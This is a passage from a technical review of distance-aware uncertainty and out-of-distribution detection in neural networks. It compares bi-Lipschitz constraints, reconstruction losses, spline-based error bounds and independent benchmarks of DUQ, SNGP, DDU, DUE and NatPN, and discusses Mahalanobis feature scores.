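At the maximum, x equals the gradient of F at h(x). The quadratic term makes this gradient change by at least 1/β per unit of movement in y, so h(x) can move by at most β per unit of movement in x. With G = 0, for example, h(x) = βx and the network is f(x) = (α + β)x. Making G more sharply curved reduces the slope of h towards zero.

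The bounds hold for the whole network, so they do not loosen as G gets deeper. To test how close trained networks get to their upper bound, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi fitted a one-dimensional function with a jump, which is fitted best by the steepest slope the bound allows. With the bound set to 50, their network reached 99.9% of it. Ordinary spectral normalization, which bounds a network by the product of its layer norms, reached 32.5%, so it restricts the network more than its nominal bound suggests.

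A single network of this kind can represent only gradients of convex functions, so it cannot rotate the plane by 90 degrees, even though that rotation preserves every distance. Stacking several networks removes this limit, but then the constants multiply again. Each forward pass also requires solving an optimization problem, and even one iteration takes roughly ten times as many operations as a pass through a comparable feed-forward network. A variant that needs less computation constrains only selected inputs. It suits problems where the designer knows which inputs matter, but for photographs in general, nobody can say which pixels those are.

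The design applies most directly when input and output have the same size. Keeping only some of the outputs, as in the main FashionMNIST experiment, removes the lower bound for the full input.

The BiLipNet of Wang and colleagues uses layers of the form μx + H(x), which satisfy

⟨F(x) − F(x′), x − x′⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x′‖².

This condition keeps the outputs at least μ times as far apart as the inputs. BiLipNet places orthogonal layers between these layers. The orthogonal layers rotate or reflect their inputs without changing distances, which lets the network represent maps that the first kind of layer cannot. The constants of successive layers multiply, as in a residual network. Within each H, however, a single matrix inequality covers all the sublayers and accounts for how they interact, which gives a tighter bound than multiplying their separate norms. The parameterization makes this inequality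 hold for any values of the trainable parameters, so ordinary gradient descent cannot violate it.

On the two moons dataset, Wang and colleagues gave BiLipNet and a three-layer SNGP the same guaranteed constants. With a = 0.1, where L₂/L₁ is at most 1.8, BiLipNet fully separated the crescents from the OoD points, but SNGP did not. SNGP's uncertainty looked much the same at a = 0.9, where L₂/L₁ can reach 6,859, so its guaranteed constants evidently describe the network's behavior poorly.

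In the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments, BiLipNets replaced the three groups of residual blocks in SNGP's network, and both versions had equal bounds. Batch normalization was removed from SNGP's residual branches to make its bounds valid.

| Constant a | Limit on L₂/L₁ in each group | SNGP, CIFAR-10 accuracy | BiLipNet, CIFAR-10 accuracy | SNGP, CIFAR-100 accuracy | BiLipNet, CIFAR-100 accuracy |
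|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.3 million | 76.7% | 86.2% | 36.9% | 51.0% |
| 0.65 | 494 | 72.5% | 86.7% | 33.0% | 55.2% |
| 0.35 | 18.6 | 62.7% | 84.5% | 26.5% | 54.4% |

BiLipNet was more accurate with its strictest bound than SNGP was with its loosest. BiLipNet's 87% on CIFAR-10 is still far below the 96% of an ordinary Wide ResNet, though removing batch normalization may account for some of the gap. BiLipNet was better calibrated than SNGP on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its calibration error was nearly twice SNGP's at every setting (0.230 against 0.131 at a = 0.95), although Wang and colleagues describe it as slightly higher.

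This comparison covers accuracy and calibration on clean and corrupted images. It shows that networks with a real lower bound lose less accuracy when the parameterization is better, but it does not test whether the bound improves the detection of OoD images. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also tried BiLipNet as the extractor for DUQ, but could not find settings that made it competitive.

### Losses that reward keeping the input

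A designer who does not want to change the architecture can add a term to the training loss. A reconstruction loss adds a second network, the decoder d, which tries to rebuild the input from its features. Training then minimizes

classification loss + λ‖x − d(f(x))‖².

If the extractor merged two different training images, the decoder could rebuild at most one of them correctly.

This gives a lower bound of a sort. Suppose that the decoder has Lipschitz constant M and rebuilds both x and x′ to within an error ε. By the triangle inequality,

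‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2ε)/M.

The bound applies only to inputs that the decoder reconstructs well, and training ensures good reconstruction only for familiar inputs. If an OoD image x′ has the features of a familiar image, the decoder turns x′ into something else, so the bound does not apply.

In the two-feature example from the DUQ paper, x₂ varies in the training data but does not affect the label. A reconstruction loss rewards the extractor for representing x₂, whereas the classification loss does not. But the training values of x₂ all lie within a few units of zero, so a neuron whose output levels off beyond that range would give 1,000 nearly the same feature as 4. If x₂ were always zero in training, the extractor could ignore it and the decoder could still reconstruct every example by filling in a zero.

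Squared error also reintroduces pixel distance as the measure of similarity. When a decoder reconstructs a photograph of a road, leaving out a small brick adds less to the loss than getting the brightness of the whole road slightly wrong. An extractor with a limited number of features may therefore keep information about the brightness and discard the brick.

*Distance-informed Neural Processes* instead penalizes the weights. For each layer's weight matrix, with smallest singular value σ_min and largest singular value σ_max, it adds

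max(0, λ₁ − σ_min)² + max(0, σ_max − λ₂)².

The penalty has one term that discourages the layer from shrinking any direction too far and another that discourages it from stretching any direction too far. An iterative method estimates the layer's smallest and largest singular values, since computing all of them at every step would take too long. Unlike spectral normalization, this penalty discourages shrinkage in networks without skip connections.

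The penalty on singular values still cannot prevent a layer with fewer outputs than inputs from mapping different points to the same output. The matrix (1 0), which computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, ignores x₂, but its only singular value is 1, so it incurs no penalty when λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. The activations can also shrink distances below the lower bound. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* recommends bi-Lipschitz activations and lists softplus and ELU among them, but the slopes of both approach zero for large negative inputs. Leaky ReLU is bi-Lipschitz, but with its usual slope of 0.01, ten layers could shrink a distance by a factor of 10²⁰.

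The model around this penalty is a neural process, which predicts an output for a new input from a set of labelled examples called the context. It compares the features u of the new input with the features u_c of each context example and weights the examples by

w_c = exp(−‖u − u_c‖/√d) / Σⱼ exp(−‖u − uⱼ‖/√d),

where d is the number of features. According to the paper, these weights tend to zero for an input far from the whole context, and the model then returns to an uninformative prior. But the weights in this formula always add up to 1. With d = 1 and two context examples at distances 1 and 2, they are 0.73 and 0.27, and at distances 101 and 102 they are exactly the same. Preserved distances therefore affect which examples count most, but the weights do not register that all of them are far away.

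The paper compares constraints using a VGG-16 extractor trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OoD set. It measures detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent.

| Constraint | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.08% | 0.042 | 87.85 |
| Two-sided gradient penalty | 90.90% | 0.032 | 88.92 |
| Orthogonal weights | 90.96% | 0.034 | 88.64 |
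| Penalty on largest singular values | 91.42% | 0.015 | 89.73 |
| Penalty on smallest and largest | 91.97% | 0.011 | 90.58 |

The full penalty gave the best detection and calibration, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, penalizing only the largest singular values produced about two-thirds of the same gain in detection, even though this provides smoothness but no sensitivity in VGG-16, which has no skip connections. The full model scored 9.6 points higher than a standard softmax VGG-16, which scored 80.96, but 6.9 of those points came from switching to the neural process without any constraint.

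### Bounds based on distance to the training data

All these methods try to make feature distance reflect input distance. A different approach leaves the features alone and measures the distance between a new input and the training data directly. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, start from a simple bound for regression. Suppose that the true function and the network each change by at most L per unit of distance, and that they differ by at most ε at the training points. If τ is the training point nearest to x, the network's error at x is at most

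2L‖x − τ‖ + ε.

The true function can differ from its value at τ by up to L‖x − τ‖, and the network can change by the same amount in the opposite direction. The bound does not depend on the network's features, so it still reflects the distance between x and τ if those features collapse.

Such a bound is usually too wide to be useful. K-DAREK narrows it with splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. For example, if a straight line joins a function's known values at knots τ₁ and τ₂, and the function's second derivative is at most M in magnitude, the line's error at a point x between the knots is at most M(x − τ₁)(τ₂ − x)/2. This limit is zero at both knots and greatest halfway between them. K-DAREK passes each input coordinate through its own small network, adds up the results to form features and applies a spline to each feature. The total bound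 combines the spline error with the small networks' error multiplied by the splines' Lipschitz constant.

The small networks use spectral normalization for the upper bound it is designed to provide. When Ataei and colleagues removed it in a test on 10 cos(x), the average bound grew from 10 to 2,379. The true value stayed within the bound in both cases, but a bound of 2,379 is too loose to be useful.

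The guarantee depends on knowing L, which in practice K-DAREK estimates from the training data. In noise-free data, the steepest slope between two observed points cannot exceed the true L, so the estimate tends to be too low, which makes the bound too narrow. In a noisy version of the cosine test, the true value fell outside the bound at 1.5% of test points with the full estimate of L, at 6.6% with half of it and at 44.5% with a tenth of it. The network's predictions barely changed, so prediction error would not reveal the problem.

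Low violation rates can also come from very wide bounds. On cos(x), a K-DAREK network with 200 parameters had no violations and a mean squared error of 0.001, but its average bound was 2.07. A model that always predicted zero would need a bound of only 1, since cos(x) lies between −1 and 1.

On six regression datasets with 414 to 9,568 examples, restricted to two input features each, K-DAREK again had no violations. With intervals of three standard deviations, violation rates were 16% to 37% for DUE and 63% to 95% for SNGP. But these runs are a poor test of SNGP's uncertainty, because it had learned almost nothing. Its prediction error was about 1 on every standardized dataset, the same as always predicting the mean, while K-DAREK's error on the power-plant data was 0.27.

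Treating each coordinate separately creates a deeper problem. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) identified it in DAREK, the all-spline predecessor of K-DAREK. Suppose the knots are the training points (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The first coordinate then has knots at −1 and 1, and the second at 0 and 2. The bound adds the interpolation errors of the coordinates, so it is also zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), where there are no data. With m knots in n dimensions, the bound can be zero at mⁿ points, only m of which are training points.

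These points are a counterexample to the supposed worst-case bound as well as to the ordering of uncertainties. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − x₁ − 1 is zero at both training points, so a network that outputs zero everywhere fits them perfectly. At (−1, 2) the network's error is 2, but the supposed bound is zero, because the interpolation error there is zero and there is no fitting error at the knots to distribute among the splines. The simple bound, with L = √2 and a distance of 2, is 5.7 and holds.

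To repair the ordering, Ataei and colleagues replace the bound u(x), outside a small box around each real knot, with

max(u(x), η‖x − τ‖/Δ),

where τ is now the nearest real knot, Δ the distance from it to the nearest false one, and η an adjustable gain. They prove that with a large enough η, uncertainty never rises along the straight path from any input to its nearest real knot. The added term is not itself an error bound, as they acknowledge. In the example above, with η = 0.03 as in their two-dimensional experiment, the corrected value at (−1, 2) is 0.03, still far below the true error of 2.

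They tested the ordering by measuring the share of inputs at which uncertainty rises as the input moves directly away from the nearest real knot. In two dimensions, with five knots, the correction raised this share from 84% to 99.5% for a one-layer network. In a 100-dimensional task, locating faces in photographs, the share rose from 96% to almost 100%. A Gaussian process scored at least 99.5% on both tasks, and ensembles scored about 50%.

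The higher starting score in 100 dimensions is surprising, because 15 knots could produce about 10¹¹⁷ apparent ones there, nearly all of them false. However, the measure averages over test inputs, so it can miss failures concentrated near points that few test inputs approach. In the face task, a linear projection first reduced each photograph to 100 numbers. The bound cannot account for any difference that this projection removes, just as it could not account for one lost to feature collapse.

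## Two independent comparisons of the methods

Most of the results described so far come from the people who designed the methods. Two later studies compared the methods under the same conditions. Postels and colleagues reimplemented DUQ, SNGP, DDU and several others and tested whether the methods' scores identify wrong predictions. Charpentier and colleagues changed one component at a time in two methods. Neither group had worked on DUQ, SNGP, DUE or DDU, though each also tested a method of its own.

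### Measuring whether uncertainty tracks errors

Results on OoD detection don't depend on the network's predictions, so a detector can score perfectly even if its classifier guesses at random. Postels and colleagues wanted a test that does depend on them, so they corrupted familiar inputs by increasing amounts and checked whether uncertainty was higher where the network was wrong. They call this property calibration, but it differs from the calibration error in the SNGP experiments, which compares confidence with accuracy. Their measure depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so doubling every score would not change it.

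Their first measure is an AUROC that compares different groups from before. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one.

The second measure is the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC). It sorts the predictions from most to least certain. For each fraction q of the list, F(q) is the accuracy of the most certain q, and F_R(q) is the accuracy expected if the order were random. Then

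AULC = (average of F(q)/F_R(q) over all q) − 1,

and rAULC divides this by the AULC of a perfect ordering. A random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

For example, suppose that four predictions, from most to least certain, are right, right, wrong and right. The accuracy of the top one, two, three and four is 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, while a random order gives 0.75 on average at every point. The ratio of these accuracies to 0.75 averages 1.14, so the AULC is 0.14. Moving the wrong prediction to the end would raise the AULC to 0.25, so the rAULC is 0.56. The AUROC is 0.67, because the wrong prediction is less certain than two of the three correct ones. The lift curve penalizes confident errors more heavily than the AUROC does, since an error near the top lowers the accuracy at every later point.

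### Results on corrupted photographs

The image test used CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as fog, blur, noise and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The first column below gives the AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect predictions on these images. The other columns give ordinary OoD detection scores from the supplement, for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

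| Method | Right vs wrong, corrupted images | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | – | – | – |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.843 | 0.766 | 0.633 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.726 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.737 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.875 |

SNGP recovered about three-quarters of the ensemble's advantage over softmax entropy. DUQ did slightly worse than softmax entropy, and DDU did much worse.

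SNGP and DDU both use spectral normalization, so the constraint alone cannot account for the gap of 0.160 between them. The heads are the obvious difference. SNGP's score depends on the logits, which reflect how well an image fits the predicted class, whereas DDU's density depends only on where the features lie. According to the appendix, the two networks were also trained with different optimizers, and 30% of DDU's units were switched off at random during training, compared with 10% of SNGP's.

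DUQ's result provides little evidence about the gradient penalty, because the appendix lists 0 as the best penalty weight on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. At that weight, DUQ is a distance-based head on an unconstrained feature extractor. Postels and colleagues chose settings by the loss on held-out familiar data, which doesn't measure sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had chosen a weight of 0.5 using a different criterion. The settings behind the table are somewhat uncertain, because the appendix describes a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 but the main text describes a ResNet-50.

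The OoD scores on STL-10 also need careful interpretation, because nine of its ten classes occur in CIFAR-10. A low score may just mean that a method treats a new picture of a ship as a ship. Oddly, the ensemble separated CIFAR-10 from STL-10 better than from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10.

### Driving scenes

Postels and colleagues also extended the methods to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, sky or building to every pixel. They used artificially corrupted street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset and scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. In the simulator, they could change the light or the rain while keeping the route and the objects the same. They trained the networks on scenes with the sun overhead, then tested them on scenes with the sun lowered in steps to five degrees below the horizon.

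All the methods segmented the scenes about equally well, but their uncertainty scores differed widely. DDU's AUROC fell as low as 0.467, slightly worse than chance, and Postels and colleagues note that its calibration dropped markedly on the simulated scenes in particular. In one example with the sun below the horizon, the networks labelled most of the sky as building. The softmax network was the most confident in this error, while SNGP and Monte Carlo dropout assigned it higher uncertainty.

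An earlier version of the paper, which averaged the uncertainty over each image, reports results for the change in the time of day. The rAULC was 0.26 for softmax entropy, 0.67 for SNGP and 0.91 for dropout. MIR, a method from the same group that adds a reconstruction loss and fits Gaussians to the features, scored 0.73. SNGP and MIR, which use a single pass, thus did much better than softmax entropy but worse than dropout, which averages several passes. Dropout also came first when the weather changed.

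That accuracy takes more time at inference, which is why single-pass methods were developed. For CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-50, dropout with ten passes took 5.17 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.44 for SNGP and 0.36 for softmax. In training, SNGP took 2.47 milliseconds per image and DUQ 3.68, compared with 1.14 for softmax. Slower training matters less because it happens only once, while a car that must process each frame in real time may not have time for ten passes.

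### Whether DDU's density should predict errors

DDU is designed to use softmax entropy, rather than the density, to detect errors caused by ambiguity, a division that Hofman and colleagues also describe. Testing the density alone therefore leaves out half of the method.

Suppose, for example, that a test contains 100 clean images, of which the network classifies 95 correctly, and 100 corrupted ones, of which it classifies 75 correctly. A score separates clean from corrupted images perfectly but orders the images within each group at random. Its AUROC is 1 for detecting corruption but only 0.70 for telling right from wrong predictions, because most of the corrupted images are still classified correctly. If all the images in the test are equally corrupted, the second figure falls to 0.5. DDU's 0.673 could therefore come from a score that detects unfamiliar images well but does not measure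 error.

In this study, though, DDU was a poor detector. Its AUROC was 0.663 for SVHN and 0.638 for CIFAR-100, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 0.979 and 0.913. The architecture doesn't explain a gap this large, since DDU had reached 0.948 on SVHN with a ResNet-50 in the original experiments. Postels and colleagues built on public code for DUQ, SNGP and DUE but do not list any for DDU. The low scores may therefore reflect their version of DDU, including its training settings, more than the method. This weakens the criticism of DDU, but it also means the division of labour cannot be the whole explanation.

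The ensemble's result is harder to reconcile with the defence. Postels and colleagues scored the ensemble by mutual information, which measures only epistemic uncertainty, as DDU's density is meant to. Yet this score predicted errors better than any other in the table above. This makes sense if corruption causes many errors by moving inputs outside what the network has learned. The ensemble's members would then disagree about the label, whereas a density measures only how unusual the features are, whether or not the label is in doubt.

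Postels and colleagues suggest that single-pass methods are poorly calibrated because they treat the network's weights as fixed. A full account of uncertainty would average the distribution of the features over all weights that are plausible given the training data. Methods such as DDU compute this distribution for only one set of weights and so miss part of the variation. This may be why ensembles did best, but it cannot explain why DDU did worse than softmax entropy, which also comes from a single network with fixed weights. That result fits better with their other suggestion, that a density using all the information in the features can be a poor guide to errors because some of that information is unrelated to whether a prediction is correct.

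Some methods with density heads also did well. DCU, another method in the comparison, first trains the network to recognize altered copies of the same image among other images (contrastive learning). It then fits one Gaussian per class to the features, much as DDU does. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, DCU had an AUROC of 0.992 for SVHN and 0.921 for CIFAR-100, and MIR had 0.916 and 0.840. Both methods encourage informative features, and both did far better than this version of DDU, which had a similar head but relied on spectral normalization.

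### Whether a stronger constraint helps

If a constraint improves uncertainty by preventing collapse, tightening it should help, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this on MNIST by varying the strength of each method's constraint and measuring calibration on rotated digits, which become harder to recognize as the angle grows. The correlations between constraint strength and calibration were as follows.

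| Method | Setting varied | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Weight of the gradient penalty | −0.83 |
| DDU | Spectral norm bound | −0.30 |
| SNGP | Spectral norm bound | 0.58 |
| MIR | Weight of the reconstruction loss | 0.76 |

For DUQ and MIR, a larger setting means a stronger constraint, so the sign of the correlation is clear. A stronger gradient penalty in DUQ went with worse calibration, and a stronger reconstruction loss in MIR went with better calibration. For DDU and SNGP, a larger bound means a weaker constraint, and Postels and colleagues do not say whether they reversed the sign to account for this. If they did, a tighter bound went with better calibration in SNGP and worse calibration in DDU. If they did not, the reverse holds.

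On either reading, the same constraint was associated with better uncertainty estimates in one method and worse in the other, so there is no sign of a general benefit. The two coefficients may also be partly noise. The search for the best bound covered eleven values, from 1 to 15. If each coefficient was calculated from one result per value, its absolute value would have to exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level, and neither does. A correlation can also miss a benefit that peaks at a moderate strength, and DUQ's detection of MNIST peaked that way in the original experiments on FashionMNIST.

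These networks probably had no lower bound on their sensitivity. They had three hidden layers of 100 units, and Postels and colleagues mention no skip connections, without which spectral normalization does not prevent collapse. Even if the networks had skip connections, the theorem on residual blocks requires a bound below 1, and the search included no bound that low. The results for SNGP and DDU are therefore better evidence about smoothness than about sensitivity. DUQ's penalty does not need skip connections, and its result, which is the clearest of the three, counts against the penalty.

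The supplement plots OoD detection against strength for the same networks, with FashionMNIST and Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets) as the unfamiliar inputs, but gives no coefficients for these plots. Postels and colleagues report a relationship for MIR and dropout but none for the methods with a Lipschitz constraint. They report the same pattern for networks trained on FashionMNIST.

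They suspect that the constraint preserves the wrong distance, since Euclidean distance between pixels means little for images. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that the constraint preserves no distance at all. To rule that out, they would have had to measure how far apart the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs were as the bound changed.

The good result for reconstruction did not hold when the earlier version of the paper repeated the test with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. There, a stronger reconstruction loss went with worse calibration and worse detection. Postels and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty density models have in separating these two datasets. If they are right, keeping more information about the input can make results worse when the head uses that information badly.

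### Changing one component at a time

Charpentier and colleagues studied DUE and their own NatPN (natural posterior network). NatPN fits a normalizing flow to the features and converts the density at a new input into a number n of imaginary observations. Its prediction is then a weighted average,

p = (n₀p₀ + n·p_net) / (n₀ + n),

where p_net is the network's own prediction, p₀ a cautious default and n₀ the weight of that default. With two classes, n₀ = 1, a default of 50% and a network prediction of 90%, an input with n = 9 receives 86%. If n falls to 0.1 because the features are unfamiliar, the prediction drops to 54%.

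Their test of the constraint compared extractors without skip connections, extractors with them, and extractors with both skip connections and spectral normalization. The test kept the rest of the architecture fixed, unlike the earlier comparisons of Wide ResNets with VGG networks. It does not completely isolate the effect of the geometry, because skip connections also make networks easier to train.

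They first examined collapse on two clouds of points in the plane, like those in the DUE paper. Networks without skip connections tended to discard the coordinate that did not separate the classes. Adding skip connections alone largely prevented this. Adding spectral normalization with a loose bound as well made little further difference to the network's behavior.

That last result matters for the image experiments, where Charpentier and colleagues used validation data to choose bounds of 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN. Bounds this loose may have changed the networks little, which could explain why normalization didn't clearly improve detection on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, which contains microscope images of tissue that may be cancerous. Their results show that the bounds people choose in practice add little benefit beyond that of skip connections on the harder tasks. A much tighter bound might behave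 differently, but it would probably reduce accuracy.

On the two clouds, features trained with a reconstruction loss but no skip connections still collapsed onto a line. The loss helped somewhat on MNIST but not on CIFAR-100, much as Postels and colleagues had found for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the image networks, the decoder started from the last residual block, before pooling. The loss therefore encouraged the network to keep information that pooling could still discard before the features reached the uncertainty head. The reconstructed CIFAR images had also lost much of their detail.

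### When generalization and detection conflict

The constrained networks' lower accuracy on coloured digits showed that sensitivity is a disadvantage when an irrelevant property of the input changes. Charpentier and colleagues made these digits by setting one of the three colour channels to zero.

The same coloured digits were also among the OoD datasets. The network's features cannot be ideal for both classifying these digits and detecting them as OoD. If a coloured 3 has the same features as a grey 3, the prediction is correct but the detector fails. If its features differ, detection becomes possible, but the classifier has to handle features it has never seen. Camelyon's tissue images from other hospitals likewise serve both as a test of generalization and as OoD data.

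The trade-off that Charpentier and colleagues report is therefore partly a product of the test design, but it is still real. A hospital might want a model to read slides from a new scanner correctly, or to refer them to a pathologist, and the constraint doesn't distinguish between these goals. In principle, a network could keep colour in features that its uncertainty head uses and its classifier doesn't. DUE and NatPN train both on the same features, so nothing encourages that separation.

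### Pre-training and the choice of head

Changing the data used to pre-train the extractor had a much clearer effect. This test used CIFAR-100 as the task and a ResNet-50 as the extractor. Charpentier and colleagues started with an untrained extractor, one pre-trained on CIFAR-100 itself or one pre-trained on ImageNet, and then trained the extractor and head together. The table gives the AUROC for five OoD datasets, including CelebA, which consists of photographs of faces. The last dataset is SVHN with its pixel values multiplied far beyond their normal range, which should make it easy to detect.

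| OoD images | DUE, no pre-training | DUE, CIFAR-100 | DUE, ImageNet | NatPN, no pre-training | NatPN, CIFAR-100 | NatPN, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.827 | 0.788 | 0.922 | 0.779 | 0.657 | 0.920 |
| STL-10 | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.896 | 0.781 | 0.661 | 0.908 |
| CelebA | 0.656 | 0.746 | 0.722 | 0.762 | 0.581 | 0.648 |
| Camelyon | 0.730 | 0.756 | 0.973 | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.978 |
| Rescaled SVHN | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
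| Mean | 0.800 | 0.817 | 0.902 | 0.858 | 0.769 | 0.891 |

For DUE, replacing CIFAR-100 with ImageNet raised the mean from 0.817 to 0.902. Every version detected the rescaled images perfectly, so including them understates the gain. Without them, the mean rose from 0.771 to 0.878. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 also rose, from 76.4% to 82.4%. Adding spectral normalization on the same task brought no significant improvement.

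The benefit was uneven. DUE became slightly worse at detecting faces, and NatPN's mean was only 0.033 higher with ImageNet pre-training than with none. STL-10 is a lenient test because its images come from ImageNet, so the extractor may have seen them during pre-training. House numbers and tissue slides do not have this problem, and DUE's gains on them were larger.

The quality and quantity of the pre-training data also mattered. DUE's mean fell to 0.749 with heavy noise added to the CIFAR-100 images and to 0.724 with only a tenth of the images, both below the 0.800 for training from scratch. These results support the suggestion by Pearce and colleagues that a network which learns more varied features is less likely to confuse unfamiliar inputs with familiar ones. The pre-training data provide this variety without a lower bound on sensitivity.

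The head could matter even more. On CIFAR-100, replacing a simple flow in NatPN with a more flexible one raised the mean AUROC from 0.510 to 0.729. Training NatPN's head on a fixed extractor gave a mean of 0.535, and training both together gave 0.639. DUE's mean hardly changed between these two procedures (0.748 and 0.747), and it stayed between 0.757 and 0.762 across five kernels. Most comparisons of complete methods change the constraint and the head together, so it is easy to attribute an effect of this size to the constraint when it comes from the head.

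Charpentier and colleagues also compared different extractor designs, all pre-trained on ImageNet. Swin, a Transformer for images, gave mean AUROCs of 0.899 with DUE and 0.902 with NatPN, close to the ResNet-50's 0.902 and 0.891. The theorem on residual blocks does not cover Swin's attention blocks, so this level of detection evidently did not require a guaranteed lower bound.

Swin was the only extractor that did not detect the rescaled SVHN images perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.933 for NatPN and 0.975 for DUE. Charpentier and colleagues write that it cannot detect them, which overstates the problem. Layer normalization is a likely cause, because it removes most of the overall scale of its input. NatPN's AUROC for the ordinary SVHN images was nearly the same, at 0.942, as one would expect if scaling the images barely affected the features. The features reflected little of the very large Euclidean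 distance between the inputs.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has retested some of the methods, usually as complete systems. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* credits Postels and others with a warning that single-pass estimates are sensitive to architecture and training choices. That warning fits the experiments on DUE and NatPN better than it fits the 2022 comparison by Postels and others, which mainly found that the estimates predict errors poorly when conditions change.

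*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) tests epistemic uncertainty more directly, on 13 datasets for which the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties are known. It measures how well the ranking of inputs by estimated uncertainty agrees with the ranking by true uncertainty. SNGP-Het, a variant of SNGP, and VLGP had the best agreement for both kinds of uncertainty. SNGP-Het also did far better than deep kernel learning, which likewise puts a Gaussian process on learned features. The two differ in spectral normalization, but also in how they construct and approximate the Gaussian process, so the result is good evidence that SNGP-Het works well but only weak evidence that spectral normalization is the reason.

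The same benchmark shows why OoD detection is an unreliable stand-in for epistemic uncertainty. When a shift moved inputs away from the training data, the methods ranked much the same in OoD detection as in the benchmark. In a test with red and white wines, however, the epistemic uncertainty of SNGP-Het and VLGP hardly changed, even though these two tracked the true epistemic uncertainty within the white-wine data far more closely than the ensembles did. Comparing the methods only by detection in the wine test would have missed this main strength.

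*Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) compares DDU with a variant of SNGP. The dynamic aperture of a particle accelerator is the region in which particles stay on stable paths, and the task is to classify starting conditions as stable or unstable. DDU did slightly better on the full test set, but the SNGP variant gave more sensible uncertainty maps for individual accelerator configurations. DDU was more uncertain in the stable region than in the unstable one for two configurations, and it was unreliable for a third.

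The paper attributes this to DDU's use of a single Gaussian for each class, whereas the SNGP variant models class-dependent noise. But it judges the maps partly by whether uncertainty is high at the boundary between stable and unstable conditions, where the classes overlap. Much of that uncertainty is aleatoric, which DDU measures with softmax entropy. The paper's criticism is fair if the maps used the combined method, but if they show the density alone, they repeat the mismatch in the tests of Postels and others. DDU's higher uncertainty inside a well-separated stable region is harder to explain this way.

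There is still little evidence on pre-trained Transformers. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library, includes a benchmark of ViT-B/16, an image Transformer pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet and then trained further on the standard version. The benchmark covers ensembles and temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence after training. An ensemble of three raised accuracy from 80.67% to 82.19%. The benchmark does not show how a distance-based head would have compared.

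*Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) proposes a small add-on that turns a pre-trained model's logits into an estimate of uncertainty, and compares it with DUQ and SNGP on image classification and question answering. The add-on gave better uncertainty estimates than DUQ and SNGP in every setting except one, where the familiar questions were science questions from OpenBookQA and the unfamiliar ones came from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. The add-on did not reduce accuracy.

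One explanation in the paper is that DUQ has to learn a separate matrix for each class and SNGP a covariance for each class. That would be a problem with fitting these heads to an existing model, and would not be evidence about whether sensitivity helps. Comparisons run by a method's developers also favour their own method, as may have happened in the original DUQ, SNGP and DDU papers. Testing the constraint on a Transformer would require training the same model and head with and without it, then checking both the feature distances and the uncertainty scores, which none of these benchmarks does.

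## Detection from features without a sensitivity constraint

Distance-based scores often work well on ordinary classifiers, so a network does not need a bi-Lipschitz constraint to produce useful feature distances. When these scores do fail, the cause is sometimes the score itself rather than feature collapse.

### Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores

The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, works with any trained classifier. It computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class means. The score of a new feature vector z is

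min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The inverse matrix gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features of a class barely vary. Sharing one matrix between the classes avoids the shortage of examples that DDU faces when it estimates a separate matrix for each class. On ImageNet, the shared matrix uses all 1.3 million training images instead of about 1,300 per class.

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from z to its k-th closest training feature. It assumes nothing about the shape of the clusters, but it requires keeping the training features in memory and weights all directions equally.

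In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested both scores on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, which are general-purpose models trained without a bi-Lipschitz constraint. The table shows the share of OoD images that are accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, so lower is better. SwinV2-B is an image Transformer.

| Score | Mean of 44 ImageNet models | SwinV2-B on ImageNet | Mean of 8 CIFAR-100 models |
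|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 43.4% | 62.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 40.0% | 50.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 41.6% | 52.5% |
| Mahalanobis, unit-length features | 34.9% | 26.7% | 44.1% |

On average, both distance-based scores beat softmax confidence, so distances in ordinary feature space are useful for detection. The last row gives results with every feature vector divided by its length before the means, covariance and score are computed. This change alone improved the Mahalanobis score for 41 of the 44 ImageNet models.

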